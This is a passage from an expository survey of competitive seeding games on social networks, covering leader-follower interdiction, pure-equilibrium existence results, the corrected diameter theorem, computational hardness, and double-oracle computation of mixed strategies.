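*A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games* (Tanınmış and Sinnl, 2021) gives an exact method for a related contest, in which a leader blocks some of the follower's options and the follower then chooses from the rest to maximize a payoff with diminishing returns. Branch-and-cut divides the leader's choices into smaller and smaller groups while adding constraints that rule out choices that cannot be optimal. Research on placing shops also uses this approach, including *An efficient branch-and-cut approach for the sequential competitive facility location problem* (2025).

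Tanınmış and colleagues' 2019 paper studies a game in which B chooses seeds under the linear threshold model. A then tries to minimize B's spread by deactivating some of those seeds, for instance by paying them to stay silent.

This reply changes which seeds B should choose. Suppose a network has two separate groups, of 10 and 8 people. Within each group, everyone knows everyone else and every link transmits. Without A, B would put one seed in each group and win all 18 people. If A can deactivate one seed, it deactivates the one in the larger group, and B keeps 8 people. If B instead puts both seeds in the larger group, B keeps 9 people, everyone in that group except the deactivated seed.

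The researchers evaluated every possible seed set on artificial networks. With 20 people, three seeds for B and one deactivation for A, this took an average of 53 minutes. With 30 people, four seeds and two deactivations, it took about 39 hours. The larger game is slow because B has 27,405 possible seed sets and each takes about five seconds to evaluate, since the thresholds are random and the program must average over many draws. The number of replies isn't the cause, because A has only six for each seed set.

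### Searching with an approximate follower

For larger networks, Tanınmış and colleagues search by swapping seeds and estimating A's reply to each new set. Their better method, *tabu search*, makes the best of a selection of swaps at each step, even if the new set is worse than the current one, and never returns to a set it has already tried. In the 30-person tests with equal costs, it came within 0.03% of the best result on average, with a three-hour limit.

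The search's performance is harder to judge when nobody can compute the best result. On a network of 200 physicists, with 10 seeds for B and two deactivations for A, the search started from the people with the most outgoing links. The best set it had found was worth about 30 people after one hour, 62 after 12 hours and 72 after 24 hours. Better sets may well have existed, since the search was still improving late in the run.

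Calculating A's reply takes most of the computing time, so Tanınmış and colleagues suggest using a heuristic instead. But if the heuristic finds a weak reply, B's seeds will look better than they are. Suppose B tests a seed set on a network of 1,000 people where everybody ends up with one product or the other, and a greedy reply wins 300. If greedy has its 63% guarantee, the best reply wins at most 300/0.632, or about 475. B can then count on keeping about 525 people, rather than the 700 it kept in the test. If the greedy reply wins more than about 632 people, B gets no guarantee from this calculation.

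### Models where the reply has a formula

The leader's problem is easier when players can vary their effort continuously instead of making a yes-or-no choice about each person. The follower's best reply may then have a formula, which the leader can use in its own calculation.

Lindamulage De Silva and colleagues use such a formula in their model of regional advertising budgets. They prove that the game always has a leader-follower equilibrium, and that in equilibrium the leader spends money only in regions where the follower's best reply is to spend nothing. Spending too little to deter the follower would be a waste, since the follower would take the region anyway.

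In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025), an adversary leads and a defender replies, each sending messages to shift opinions on a network. Both want to keep their own effort low, and costs grow with the square of opinions and effort, so the best reply is a fixed multiple of current opinions. The calculation goes through a limited number of rounds of "I think that you think":

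1. Each player starts with a guess about the other, based on the last messages sent.
2. The defender computes a reply to the adversary's expected plan, and the adversary makes a new plan that allows for this reply.
3. After the last round, the defender computes one more reply, this time to the adversary's actual plan.

The players follow their plans briefly, then observe the network again and recalculate, because forecasts on social platforms are rarely reliable for more than a few days.

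The follower in a sequential opinion game isn't always a competitor. *Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization* (Rastgoftar, 2025) models stubborn people as the leaders and the rest of the public as the followers, who choose how open to be to other opinions. Both sides want the average opinion to reach the same target, so the leaders have no reason to guard against a hostile reply.

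### When the follower does something else

In a constant-sum game, the leader has little to fear from a follower who replies badly. By seeding persons 3 and 9, B keeps at least 8 of the 11 people in the line, and it keeps 9 if A mistakenly seeds person 2. The only drawback is that B might be too careful. If B knew that A always seeds the middle person, it could seed persons 5 and 7 and keep 10. But if A then replied well, on person 4 or 8, B would keep only 7. Seeding 5 and 7 is better on average if A seeds the middle person more than a third of the time.

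Ties among A's best replies don't matter in constant-sum games either, because all of those replies leave A's opponent with the same payoff. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026) studies two senders with opposite aims, one of whom sees the other's choice before making its own, and for this reason it needs no rule for how the second sender breaks ties.

When the payoffs don't add up to a constant, a small mistake by A can lose B many people. Suppose a network has a line of 2,000 people and a separate group of 1,001 people who all know each other. B seeds person 1,000 on the line. A can win 1,000 people by seeding the next person along, or 1,001 by seeding someone in the group. A perfect follower chooses the group, and B keeps all 2,000 people on the line. If A underestimates the size of the group by two people, it chooses the line instead, and B keeps only 1,000. A loses one person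 by this mistake, and B loses 1,000. A cautious leader might prefer to seed the group and keep 1,001 people, since A would then do far better on the line.

Beck's dissertation on two-level optimization gives an example where tiny deviations in the follower's decision lead to arbitrarily large differences in the outcome. This matters for seeding in practice because real followers use greedy algorithms and noisy simulations. A follower guaranteed only 63% of the best possible result might fall short of it by far more than one person in a thousand.

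If the separate group had exactly 1,000 people, A's two replies would tie. *Non-zero-sum Stackelberg Budget Allocation Game for Computational Advertising* (2019) uses the optimistic version of the leader's problem, in which the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. In its model, each player buys a limited number of advertising outlets, and the follower can lure away customers the leader has already won. If the leader reaches a customer with probability 3/4 and the follower would lure that customer away with probability 1/3, the leader keeps the customer with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The follower has no reason to favour the leader when two sets of outlets are equally good for the follower, so a firm using this model should check how much it would lose if the follower chose the other set.

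A leader can also allow for the follower's mistakes. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the follower chooses at random but favours better replies, and a number λ measures how strongly. At λ = 0, the follower ignores what the leader has done, and as λ grows, its choice approaches the best reply. In the standard version, the probability of each reply is proportional to e^(λ × payoff). With λ = 1, a follower choosing between replies worth 3 and 2 picks the better one 73% of the time. The leader can plan for this only if it knows both λ and the follower's goal, and a firm facing a new competitor may have no past launches from which to estimate either.

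## Checking whether simultaneous choices can settle

When both players choose one seed each at the same moment, there is a direct way to look for a pure equilibrium:

1. Make a table with a row for each person A could seed and a column for each person B could seed, and write both payoffs in every cell.
2. In each column, mark A's highest payoff. In each row, mark B's highest payoff. If several are equally high, mark them all.
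3. Look for a cell with both marks. Every such cell is a pure equilibrium, and if there are none, the game has no pure equilibrium.

Tzoumas, Amanatidis and Markakis, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of a Competitive Diffusion Process over Social Networks*, give an example with only three people. Person 1 influences person 2, who influences person 3, and influence never runs the other way. A wins every tie, including when both players seed the same person. With A's payoff first and best replies in bold, the table is:

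| | B seeds 1 | B seeds 2 | B seeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seeds 1 | **3**, 0 | 1, **2** | **2**, 1 |
| A seeds 2 | 2, **1** | **2**, 0 | 1, **1** |
| A seeds 3 | 1, **2** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

No cell has two bold numbers. A wants to copy B when B chooses person 1 or 2, and B never wants to choose the same person as A.

The table grows quickly with the budget. On the 18-person ring, it has 324 cells with one seed each, 23,409 with two and 665,856 with three. If links can fail, each cell also needs many simulations, and a small error can put a mark in the wrong cell when two payoffs are nearly equal.

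If the rules treat both players alike, a list of best replies is enough. Roshanbin (2014), in *The Competitive Diffusion Game in Classes of Graphs*, describes a network of 36 people in which six of them, r1 to r6, form a ring and everyone else hangs off one of the six. Counting the person on the ring, the groups have 11, 5, 9, 1, 7 and 3 members. Under the cancellation rule, no pure equilibrium can include a seed outside the ring, so only six people matter:

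| Rival's seed | Best reply | Reply wins | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | r4 | 17 | 19 |
| r2 | r1 | 21 | 15 |
| r3 | r6 | 21 | 15 |
| r4 | r3 | 25 | 11 |
| r5 | r2 | 25 | 11 |
| r6 | r1 | 25 | 11 |

A pure equilibrium requires two people who are each other's best reply, and no such pair exists. Wherever the players start, their best replies eventually cycle from r1 to r4, r3, r6 and back to r1.

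Some pairs of seeds can be ruled out without checking. Etesami and Başar (2014), in *Complexity of Equilibrium in Diffusion Games on Social Networks*, prove that under cancellation both seeds of a pure equilibrium must lie in the same *block*, a part of the network that stays connected if any one member is removed. If a single person stands between the two seeds' blocks, at least one player gains by moving to that person.

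### The diameter theorem and its mistake

In 2010, Alon and colleagues tried to replace the table with one simple property of the network, its *diameter*, which is the number of links between the two people who are furthest apart. In a network of diameter at most two, any two people are friends or have a friend in common. Alon and colleagues stated that every such network has a pure equilibrium for any number of players, with one seed each and the cancellation rule.

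Their argument uses a *potential function*, a single score for the whole arrangement of seeds that rises whenever any player makes a profitable move. The score can't rise forever, so the profitable moves must run out, and the players are then at a pure equilibrium. Call a seed together with its friends the seed's circle. For two players, the score is

Φ = 2 × (number of people in at least one circle) + (1 if the seeds are friends, 0 if not).

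Suppose that nobody adopts after the first step. A then wins the people in its own circle who are not in B's, and it also keeps its seed if that person happens to be B's friend. So A's payoff is

(number of people in A's circle but not in B's) + (1 if the seeds are friends, 0 if not).

Now let A move to a seed that pays more.

1. The payoff rises by at least 1, and the second term can supply at most 1. So the first term can't fall.
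2. If the first term rises, the two circles together contain more people. That adds at least 2 to Φ, while the other part of Φ can fall by at most 1.
3. If the first term stays the same, the second must have risen from 0 to 1, and Φ rises by 1 as well.

Φ therefore rises by at least 1 with every profitable move. On a network of N people it can't exceed 2N + 1, so the players stop after roughly 2N moves at most.

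The mistake is the assumption that nobody adopts after the first step. Alon and colleagues inferred this from the diameter, reasoning that anyone outside both circles is two links from each seed, so both products must arrive together and cancel. But a person who cancels at step 1 passes nothing on, which can prevent one of the products from arriving. In a network of five people, a, b, x, y and w, person y is friends with all the others, x is also friends with a and w, and there are no other links, so the diameter is two. If A seeds a and B seeds b, then y hears from both and cancels, while x adopts A. Person w now hears only from x and adopts A at step 2. A wins 3 people, but the formula gives 2.

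This small network still has a pure equilibrium, with one player on y and the other on b, but other networks have none. *A comment on pure-strategy Nash equilibria in competitive diffusion games* (Takehara, Hachimori and Shigeno, 2012) identified the error and gave a network of diameter two on which two players have no pure equilibrium. That network has only nine people, according to *Multi-Player Diffusion Games on Graph Classes* (Bulteau, Froese and Talmon, 2014), so the theorem fails on a network whose whole table has 81 cells.

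Alon, Feldman and colleagues, in *Erratum*, accepted the correction and offered two repairs. One puts a stronger condition on the network. For two players, the people who remain after removing any one person and all of that person's friends must still be within two links of one another. (For n players, the same must hold after removing any n − 1 people and their friends.) When the two seeds are not friends, this condition gives everyone else who is friends with neither seed one friend who adopts A and another who adopts B, so the two do cancel at step 2. The five-person network fails the condition because removing a and a's friends leaves b and w unconnected.

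The other repair keeps the original condition and changes the game so that people who cancel spread the cancellation to their friends. Person w then hears from x and from the cancelled y, and cancels too. This could describe contradictory rumours that leave people confused and talking about their confusion.

Alon and colleagues had argued that a diameter of two is not very restrictive, because social networks have small diameters and random networks with enough links have a diameter of two. The *Erratum* shows that random networks also meet the stronger condition if they are dense enough. In its calculation for two players and 10,000 people, each pair must be friends with a probability of about 8.6%, so each person has about 860 friends. Most real networks of that size are much sparser, and their links aren't random.

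The 2010 paper's second result still stands. It is a network of diameter three, with 156 people, on which two players have no pure equilibrium. The network has three groups of 50, in which everyone knows everyone else, and six hubs. Two hubs join each pair of groups, and each hub has 30 friends in each of its two groups. The players chase each other like this:

1. If B is in group 1, A can win at least 60 people from a hub that joins groups 2 and 3.
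2. B then has fewer than 60, and can win at least 70 by moving into one of the groups that A's hub joins.
3. A now has fewer than 60, and can win at least 60 from a hub that joins the other two groups.

Alon and colleagues check every other arrangement and find that in each, a player can do better by moving. They remark that an example of diameter four is not too hard to construct, and the 18-person ring is one. Under cancellation, the best reply to a hub is still the person opposite, and the best reply to that person is still a neighboring hub.

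### The same networks when ties are split

The diameter theorem is true for two players under the equal split, and the proof is short. Enomoto and colleagues show that on any network of diameter two, both players choosing the person with the most friends is a pure equilibrium. Call that person m. If both players choose m, each gets half of the network. Suppose A switches to another person, x.

1. Anyone outside both circles is two links from both seeds and counts half for each player.
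2. Anyone in both circles also counts half for each, except that if x and m are friends, A gets x and B gets m, which balances out.
3. So A's payoff minus B's is the number of people only in x's circle minus the number only in m's circle. This equals the size of x's circle minus the size of m's, which is never positive.
4. The payoffs add up to the number of people in the network, so A has at most half and has gained nothing by moving.

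Only distances matter under the equal split, while under cancellation the result also depends on who blocks whom along the way.

The theorem doesn't extend to longer distances or to more players. Enomoto and colleagues point to a network of diameter three, found by Dürr and Thang, on which two players have no pure equilibrium even with the equal split. They also prove that for any number of players from three upwards, some networks of diameter two have none. For three players, a ring of four people is enough:

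| Where the three players are | Who gains by moving |
|---|---|
| All on one person | Anyone: from 1⅓ to 2 by moving next door |
| Two together, the third next door | One of the pair: from 1 to 1½ by moving to the pair's other neighbour |
| Two together, the third opposite | The third: from 1⅔ to 2 by moving next to the pair |
| On three different people | The middle one: from 1 to 1⅙ by joining a neighbour |

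### Networks where two players can settle

Under cancellation, several regular kinds of network always have a pure equilibrium for two players with one seed each. Small and Mason proved this for trees, and Roshanbin found a shorter proof. Only one route joins any two people in a tree, so the best reply to a seed is that person's friend on the largest branch, and this reply wins the whole branch. The central person, c, keeps a leader safe because no branch from c has more than half of the people. If B chooses c, A's best reply is c's friend on the largest branch. The largest branch from A's seed is the one that contains c, so c is also B's best reply to A.

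Roshanbin also covers rings and grids, and Etesami and Başar cover grids and hypercubes. A hypercube has one person for each string of d zeros and ones, and two people are friends if their strings differ in exactly one place.

| Network | Pure equilibria | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | The central person and a friend on the largest branch | At least half for the central seed |
| Ring, even number of people | Any two people an odd number of links apart | Half each |
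| Ring, odd number of people | Any two different people | Half each, after one person cancels |
| Grid | Two neighbours at the centre | Half each, unless both sides have an odd number of people |
| Hypercube | Any two people an odd number of links apart | Half each |

A ring with groups of uneven size attached can have no pure equilibrium. Roshanbin reports that a network with a single loop always has one if the loop has three, four or five people. A network with a loop of six can have none, as in the 36-person network and the 18-person ring. If the groups attached to the loop are all the same size, the plain ring's equilibria still hold.

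Social networks look more like a tight core with a fringe than like a grid. Fukuzono, Hanaka and colleagues (2022), in *The Existence of a Pure Nash Equilibrium in the Two-player Competitive Diffusion*, prove that two players always have a pure equilibrium on *split graphs*, where everyone in a core knows everyone else in it and the outsiders know only core members. If both seeds are in the core, a player's payoff is the number of its seed's friends minus the number of friends the two seeds share. Consider the score

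(A's seed's friends) + (B's seed's friends) − (shared friends).

A move within the core changes this score by exactly what the mover gains. The score is therefore a potential function, and any sequence of profitable moves within the core must end. Moving out to the fringe never helps, because a seed there wins only one person against a rival in the core.

Fukuzono and colleagues studied networks like this because people's friends tend to know each other. They proved the same result for two other kinds of network with many triangles. But they also found networks that have no pure equilibrium even though every loop of four or more people has a shortcut across it, so having many triangles doesn't guarantee one.

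The number of friends people have doesn't indicate whether simultaneous choices can settle either. For the threshold model with fixed thresholds, Tzoumas and colleagues prove that nearly any distribution of friend counts is compatible with any consistent pattern of profitable moves, including any set of cycles. So a network is not more stable just because a few people are very popular and many others have few friends.

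Li and Shigeno (2021), in *Nash Equilibria for Information Diffusion Games on Weighted Cycles and Paths*, determine whether an equilibrium exists on lines and rings where some people count for more than others. *Existence of pure Nash equilibria in 2-player information diffusion games* gives conditions for an equilibrium on six kinds of network when the public prefers one product.

### A third player

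The two-player results are a poor guide to a market with three firms. Two players can always settle at the centre of a grid, but Bulteau and colleagues prove that three players have no pure equilibrium on any grid at least five people long and five wide. This confirmed part of a conjecture by Roshanbin. If two of the three players are at least three rows or columns apart, some player gains by moving closer to the other two. If all three are inside a three-by-three square, some player still gains by moving, but which player gains and where they move depend on the square's position in the grid, so Bulteau and colleagues had to check those positions case by case.

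The reason is easier to see on a line of six or more people. Each of the two outer players gains by moving next to the middle one. The middle player is then left with one person and does better by jumping over a neighbour to the side with more people. That puts a different player in the middle, and the outer players again gain by moving next to the middle one.

Adding a fourth player to the line restores the equilibrium. The players can stand in neighbouring pairs, with the pairs spread evenly along the line, and each player keeps the nodes on its own side of the pair. Bulteau and colleagues prove that three is the only number of players for which long lines have no pure equilibrium. Rings have one for any number of players, and hypercubes have one for two players and for four. Knowing whether an equilibrium exists for two or three firms therefore helps little in predicting whether one will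 exist if another firm enters.

### How hard the question is in general

With two players and one seed each, a computer can fill in the payoff table. The work grows with the number of players because p players choosing among n people have about n^p possible arrangements. Etesami and Başar prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard when the number of players isn't fixed.

The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, deciding whether 3m numbers can be split into m groups of three with equal sums. It uses a network with two parts. In one part, players can claim groups of three numbers. In the other, made of nine linked stars, two players can never settle. There are m + 1 players. If the numbers can be split, m players claim one group each, the last has the stars alone, and nobody gains by moving. If they can't, some player is left with too little and does better by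 joining the player on the stars, and those two then keep changing their choices forever.

Ito, Otachi and colleagues (2014), in *Computational Complexity of Competitive Diffusion on (Un)weighted Graphs*, strengthen this by proving the problem *W[1]-hard* in the number of players, p. This is strong evidence that the exponent of n in any algorithm's running time must depend on p, as it does in n^p. They also show that if people can have different weights, including negative ones for, say, very demanding customers, the problem is NP-complete even on a network of just two separate trees. They give a fast algorithm for networks made of separate lines of equally weighted people.

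With two firms, the difficulty comes from the seed budget. Tzoumas and colleagues prove that when each firm picks k seeds in the threshold model, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is co-NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers are quick to check. This holds even if the network has no loops and the spread never lasts more than three steps. If k is small and fixed, the table is still manageable in principle. Otherwise, even confirming that one given pair is an equilibrium requires showing that neither player would do better with any other seed set.

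### When people average opinions

In all of these models, people pick one product and keep it. *Strategic Seeding of Rival Opinions* (Johnson, George and D'Souza, 2016) instead gives each person an opinion of every player, a number between 0 and 1. A player's seeds start with the highest opinion of that player, and everyone else starts almost neutral. At each step, people mix their own opinions with a weighted average of their friends'. A player's payoff is its average share of people's good opinion when the process stops.

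If the process runs until everybody agrees, a pure equilibrium always exists. Each person's starting opinion then has a weight in the final consensus that doesn't depend on who else the players have seeded. With two players, the one with the larger budget can seed the people with the most weight, and the other can choose its best reply. The first player then has no reason to change its seeds.

If the process stops earlier, there may be no pure equilibrium. In Johnson and colleagues' construction for two players with one seed each, five people form a ring in which each influences only the next, and each also has two companions outside the ring. The process stops after one step, so a seed on the ring affects itself, its two companions and the next person. If the players choose neighbouring people, the player further along gets a payoff equivalent to about 7.67 of the 15 people, and the other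 gets 7.33. If they choose people further apart, or the same person, each gets 7.5. The best reply is therefore always the person just after the rival's seed, so at least one player can always gain by switching.

If the process runs to consensus on the same network, the five people on the ring have equal weight, and any two of them form a pure equilibrium. A campaign manager would need to know both the network and when the vote or sale takes place. Johnson and colleagues warn against assuming there is time for a consensus, because networks divided into communities reach one slowly.

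### When best replies go round in circles

The chases in these examples happen while the players are planning, since nobody moves a seed after the launch. If the game has no pure equilibrium, a firm that uses software to compute a best reply, then the rival's best reply to that, and so on, will never reach a stable answer. Its final seeds depend on when someone stops the program. On Roshanbin's 36-person network, one more round can change the recommendation from r4 to r3 or r6.

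A program can detect a cycle by recording the pairs it has visited. But a cycle from one starting point doesn't prove that no pure equilibrium exists. Tzoumas and colleagues found seeding games that have a pure equilibrium even though profitable moves can cycle.

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) suggests that this could be common. It studies tables of random payoffs and calls a game *connected* if best replies can lead from every unstable pair of choices to every pure equilibrium. Among two-player games that have a pure equilibrium, the fraction that are connected goes to zero as the number of choices grows. The paper also cites an earlier result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that in nearly all such games, players can reach an equilibrium from any start if they may make any improving move, not just the best one. So a planner whose program is stuck in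 a cycle could let it choose randomly among improving moves and start it from several places. Seeding tables aren't random, so this may work better or worse on a real network.

A nearly stable pair of choices may also be enough for a firm. If the spread lasts only one step and one player wins all ties, there is always a pair of seed sets from which neither player can gain more than k people by changing its own set, where k is the number of seeds each has. Tzoumas and colleagues show that a program can find such a pair quickly by making only moves that gain a player more than k people. With five seeds each in a network of 10,000 people, neither firm would have much reason to keep adjusting its plan. For longer spreads, they prove a similar result, but the limit depends on how much the players interfere with each other and can be a large part of the network.

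Even an exact pure equilibrium protects a player only if the rival also plays its equilibrium strategy. Janssen and Vautour (2014) point out in *Finding Safe Strategies for Competitive Diffusion on Trees* that, under cancellation, a rival who knows a player's single seed can choose the same person and leave that player with nobody, so only a random choice can guarantee a player anything.

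## Computing randomized strategies when no fixed choice is stable

If a seeding game has no pure equilibrium, Nash's theorem still guarantees one in mixed strategies. The proof relies on the fact that probabilities, unlike seeds, can change gradually. It uses a rule that takes both players' mixed strategies and moves a little probability towards every seed set that would give its player a higher expected payoff than the current mix. Because a small change in the strategies changes the result only slightly, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one pair of strategies unchanged. At that pair, no seed set has a higher expected payoff than the player's mix, so neither player gains by changing alone.

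The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the pair. With 1,000 people and 10 seeds, each player has about 2.6 × 10^23 seed sets, so the payoff table has about 7 × 10^46 cells.

### The strategy with the best guarantee

In a constant-sum game, A can find an equilibrium strategy without predicting B. It looks for the mixed strategy whose worst result is as good as possible. Write s_A(S) for the probability that A chooses seed set S, and w for the payoff A can guarantee. A then solves this *linear program*:

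maximize w, subject to

sum over S of s_A(S) × f(S | T) ≥ w, for every seed set T that B could choose,

sum over S of s_A(S) = 1, and s_A(S) ≥ 0 for every S.

Each inequality ensures that A expects at least w people against one of B's seed sets. The program needs no inequalities for B's mixed strategies, because A's payoff against a mix is an average of its payoffs against the seed sets in it. B solves the matching program, and by von Neumann's theorem the two guarantees add up to the constant sum. On the 18-person ring with one seed each, the program has 18 probabilities and 18 inequalities, and the largest possible w is 9.

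If the game isn't constant-sum, the program still finds A's safest strategy. But B may have no reason to hold A down to w, so A's and B's safest strategies need not form an equilibrium. This is one reason to use each player's lead over the rival as the payoff, which always makes the game constant-sum.

### Growing a small game

Standard software can solve linear programs with thousands of probabilities, but not with 10^23. The *double oracle* method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, starts with a tiny version of the game and enlarges it only where necessary. An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns a best reply.

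1. Give each player a short list of seed sets. One set each is enough.
2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the sets on their lists.
3. Find each player's best reply to the rival's mixed strategy, searching all the seed sets in the network.
4. If a reply pays its owner more than the current mix, add it to that player's list and go back to step 2. If neither does, stop.

When the method stops, no seed set in the whole network improves on either player's mix, so the two mixes form an equilibrium of the full game. The method must stop because every round adds at least one new set and there are finitely many sets.

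On the ring, suppose both players start with only v0. The game treats them alike, so the same seeds join both lists:

| Round | Seeds on the list | Solution of the small game | Best reply in the full game | Reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v0 | v0 | v3 | 11 |
| 2 | v0, v3 | v3 | v2 | 11 |
| 3 | v0, v3, v2 | v2 | v5 | 11 |
| 4 | v0, v3, v2, v5 | v0 or v2, with probability 1/2 each | None better than the mix | 9 |

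The method finds an equilibrium after listing only four of the 18 people. How soon it finishes depends partly on which solution the solver returns, because the small games have several. In round 4, the solver could also have returned an equal mix of v3 and v5. Seed v4 wins 11 people against either one, so the method would have added v4 and continued. In round 3, the solver could have returned the equal mix of v0 and v2, and the method would have finished a round earlier.

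Each round also gives upper and lower bounds on the value of the game. A's best reply to B's current mix wins at least the value, and B's best reply to A's current mix leaves A with at most the value. A planner can stop early once the two bounds are close enough. On the ring, the bounds are 7 and 11 in each of the first three rounds and then both become 9, so no progress is visible in the early rounds.

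The number of rounds can be very large. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) notes that in some games the equilibrium uses every available choice, so the lists must grow to include them all. For example, suppose a network has no links, and an attacker and a blocker seed one person each. The blocker can help only by picking the attacker's seed, so both players must randomize over everyone in the network. For games with diminishing returns, the paper offers a different algorithm that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

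Even a simple equilibrium can take a long time to find. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which some equilibrium mixes only two choices per player, yet the algorithm can need 2^(k−1) rounds, where k measures the size of the game's description. For k = 30, that is more than 500 million rounds. The slowdown requires unlucky choices among equally good replies and solutions. For example, suppose two players each name a whole number up to a million and the higher number wins. If the oracle always answers with the next number up, the algorithm takes about a million rounds, although naming a million immediately would be an equally good reply.

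Long lists also slow down each round, so *Double Oracle Algorithm for Game-Theoretic Robot Allocation on Graphs* (2023) deletes choices with low probability in the current solution. But a deleted choice could later be added again, so the argument that the method must stop no longer applies.

### When the replies are only approximate

In seeding games, step 3 is NP-hard, so a program usually has to use a greedy algorithm or a rule of thumb. The stopping test then shows only that this procedure found no improvement. For instance, if the oracle for the ring considered only the three hubs, the method would stop in the first round with both players on v0, because another hub also wins 9. It would miss v3, which wins 11.

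In *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-based Domains*, Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe (2012) worked out what a player can still guarantee when no fixed choice of seeds is stable. In their example, an insurgency tries to win over local leaders in Afghanistan, and a defender tries to limit its support by visiting leaders and winning them over first. The two sides choose simultaneously, and a coin flip settles ties and decides who gets a leader both sides chose. The defender can vary its visits from one day, week or month to the next, so a mixed strategy is practical.

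Suppose the defender's oracle is greedy, with the usual 63% guarantee, and the attacker's is exact. When the method stops:

1. The defender's greedy reply doesn't improve on its mix, so the mix earns at least 63% of what the defender's best reply would earn.
2. That best reply earns at least the value of the game, because an equilibrium strategy would earn that much against any attack.
3. The attacker's exact reply doesn't improve on its mix either, so no attack can push the defender's payoff any lower.

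The defender is therefore guaranteed at least 63% of the value. The argument requires nonnegative payoffs, so the defender's payoff should be the number of leaders it keeps from the attacker, not the negative of the number it loses.

If the attacker's oracle is also greedy, the third step fails, because a stronger attack may exist. Tsai and colleagues say that using two greedy oracles gives no quality guarantee. The defender can still calculate an upper bound on the damage afterwards by dividing the attacker's total by 0.632, as a leader can with a greedy follower.

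The combination with the guarantee turned out to be far too slow for real networks. In simulations on artificial networks with a few highly connected people, these were roughly the largest games that each combination could solve in 20 minutes:

| Defender's oracle | Attacker's oracle | People | Seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 15 | 3 |
| Greedy | Exact | 20 | 3 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 100 | 3 |
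| Local paths | Local paths | 450 | 20 |
| Local paths | PageRank | 700 | 20 |

Filling in the whole payoff table worked for only 11 or 12 people. The local-path oracle replaces simulation with a quick estimate that ignores unlikely paths and assumes that influence from each seed takes only one path. The PageRank oracle ranks people using the method search engines developed for web pages. An attacker using it picks the highest-ranked people, and a defender picks the highest-ranked friends of the attacker's seeds.

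Tsai and colleagues also used a model of the real leadership network in one Afghan district, with 73 leaders in seven village areas and a central group. All the oracles that finished in time protected the defender about equally well on this network, because its groups are so tightly linked that a seed next to the attacker's can do nearly as well as the attacker's own. On the sparser artificial networks, defenders who used PageRank did noticeably worse. A local-path defender trained against a PageRank attacker did almost as well as one trained against a local-path attacker, and was faster to compute.

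For the larger networks, Tsai and colleagues could test the defender only against a greedy attacker, so an optimal attacker might do more damage. They also assumed that both sides know the network exactly. *Bayesian security games for controlling contagion* (Tsai, Qian and colleagues, 2013) removed this assumption with a game in which one side knows the network better than the other.

### Bidding for the same influential people

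In *Competitive Influence Maximization* (2019), Ansari, Dadgar and colleagues argue that competing firms will mostly want the same seeds. They ran four leading one-firm algorithms on each of four networks. When each algorithm picked 10 seeds, at least nine were common to all four on every network. With 40 seeds, 25 to 37 were common. The firms then compete more over how much to offer each person than over whom to approach.

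In this game, both firms start with the same list of influential people and divide a budget of whole units among them. The firm that offers a person more wins that person as a seed, and ties are broken at random. With 20 units and 25 people, each firm has 1,761,039,350,070 ways to divide its budget. Each firm's payoff is its lead over its rival, so the game is constant-sum, and its value is zero when the budgets are equal.

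Double oracle requires computing best replies quickly, so Ansari and colleagues give each influential person a fixed value. To set these values, they take backward samples of who could reach a random person, as in the one-firm algorithms, and divide the credit for that person equally among the listed people in the sample. A firm's estimated lead is the total value of the people it wins minus the total for its rival. Finding the best reply is then a simple budgeting problem that a computer can solve exactly by considering one person at a time.

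Ansari and colleagues give an example with four people worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a budget of three units. The rival always offers 2 units to the first person, and gives its last unit to the third person with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability 0.2. The best reply, offering all three units to the first person, wins 4 and loses an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, for an average lead of 1.8.

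Giving each seed a fixed value leaves out how much its worth depends on the other seeds. On the ring, this method gives each hub a value of 6. That is correct if A holds v0 and v2 and B holds v4, since A then wins 12 people and B wins 6. But if A holds v0 and nobody seeds the other hubs, A wins all 18 people.

The tests used four networks (physicists, Facebook users, file-sharing computers and Wikipedia voters) with 4,039 to 9,877 members each. With a budget of 10 units, the method took 45 to 72 rounds and less than six minutes. With 20 units, it took up to 171 rounds and 11 hours. With 30, Ansari and colleagues stopped it at an approximate solution, which still took 8 to 47 hours. The size of the network made little difference, because the firms compete only over the people on the list.

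A firm that gives one unit to each of the top people is easy to beat. On the Facebook network, the best reply to this plan won all 1,000 simulated contests at every budget. The equilibrium strategy won between 45% and 81% of its contests against the best replies to four such simple plans.

An exact equilibrium strategy would never fall behind on average, but on the file-sharing network with 20 units, the computed strategy finished an average of 51 people behind one of these replies, nearly four standard errors below zero. The fixed values probably caused this, since their average error on that network was 84 people. The loss is less than 1% of the network, but a rival who computed replies from the real spread, or seeded someone outside the list, might do better.

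The equilibrium strategy protects against a clever rival, but it can win less often than a simpler strategy against a careless one. On the Facebook network with 10 units, it won 57% of contests against a firm that divided its budget at random, while giving two units to each of the top five people won 78%.

### Choosing an algorithm instead of a seed set

Li, Bhowmick and colleagues (2015), in *GetReal*, make the game small by letting each firm choose only among existing seeding algorithms. GetReal works like this:

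1. Run each algorithm to obtain its seeds.
2. Simulate every combination of algorithms the firms could use, and record how many people each firm wins. If firms pick the same person, one of them gets that person at random.
3. If there is an algorithm that no firm would abandon when all the others use it, recommend it.
4. Otherwise, find the probabilities that make every algorithm pay equally well, and recommend that mix.

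With two firms and two algorithms, let P12 be a firm's payoff from using algorithm 1 against algorithm 2, and define the other three payoffs in the same way. If the rival uses algorithm 1 with probability p, the two algorithms pay equally well when

p × P11 + (1 − p) × P12 = p × P21 + (1 − p) × P22,

which gives

p = (P22 − P12) / (P11 − P12 − P21 + P22).

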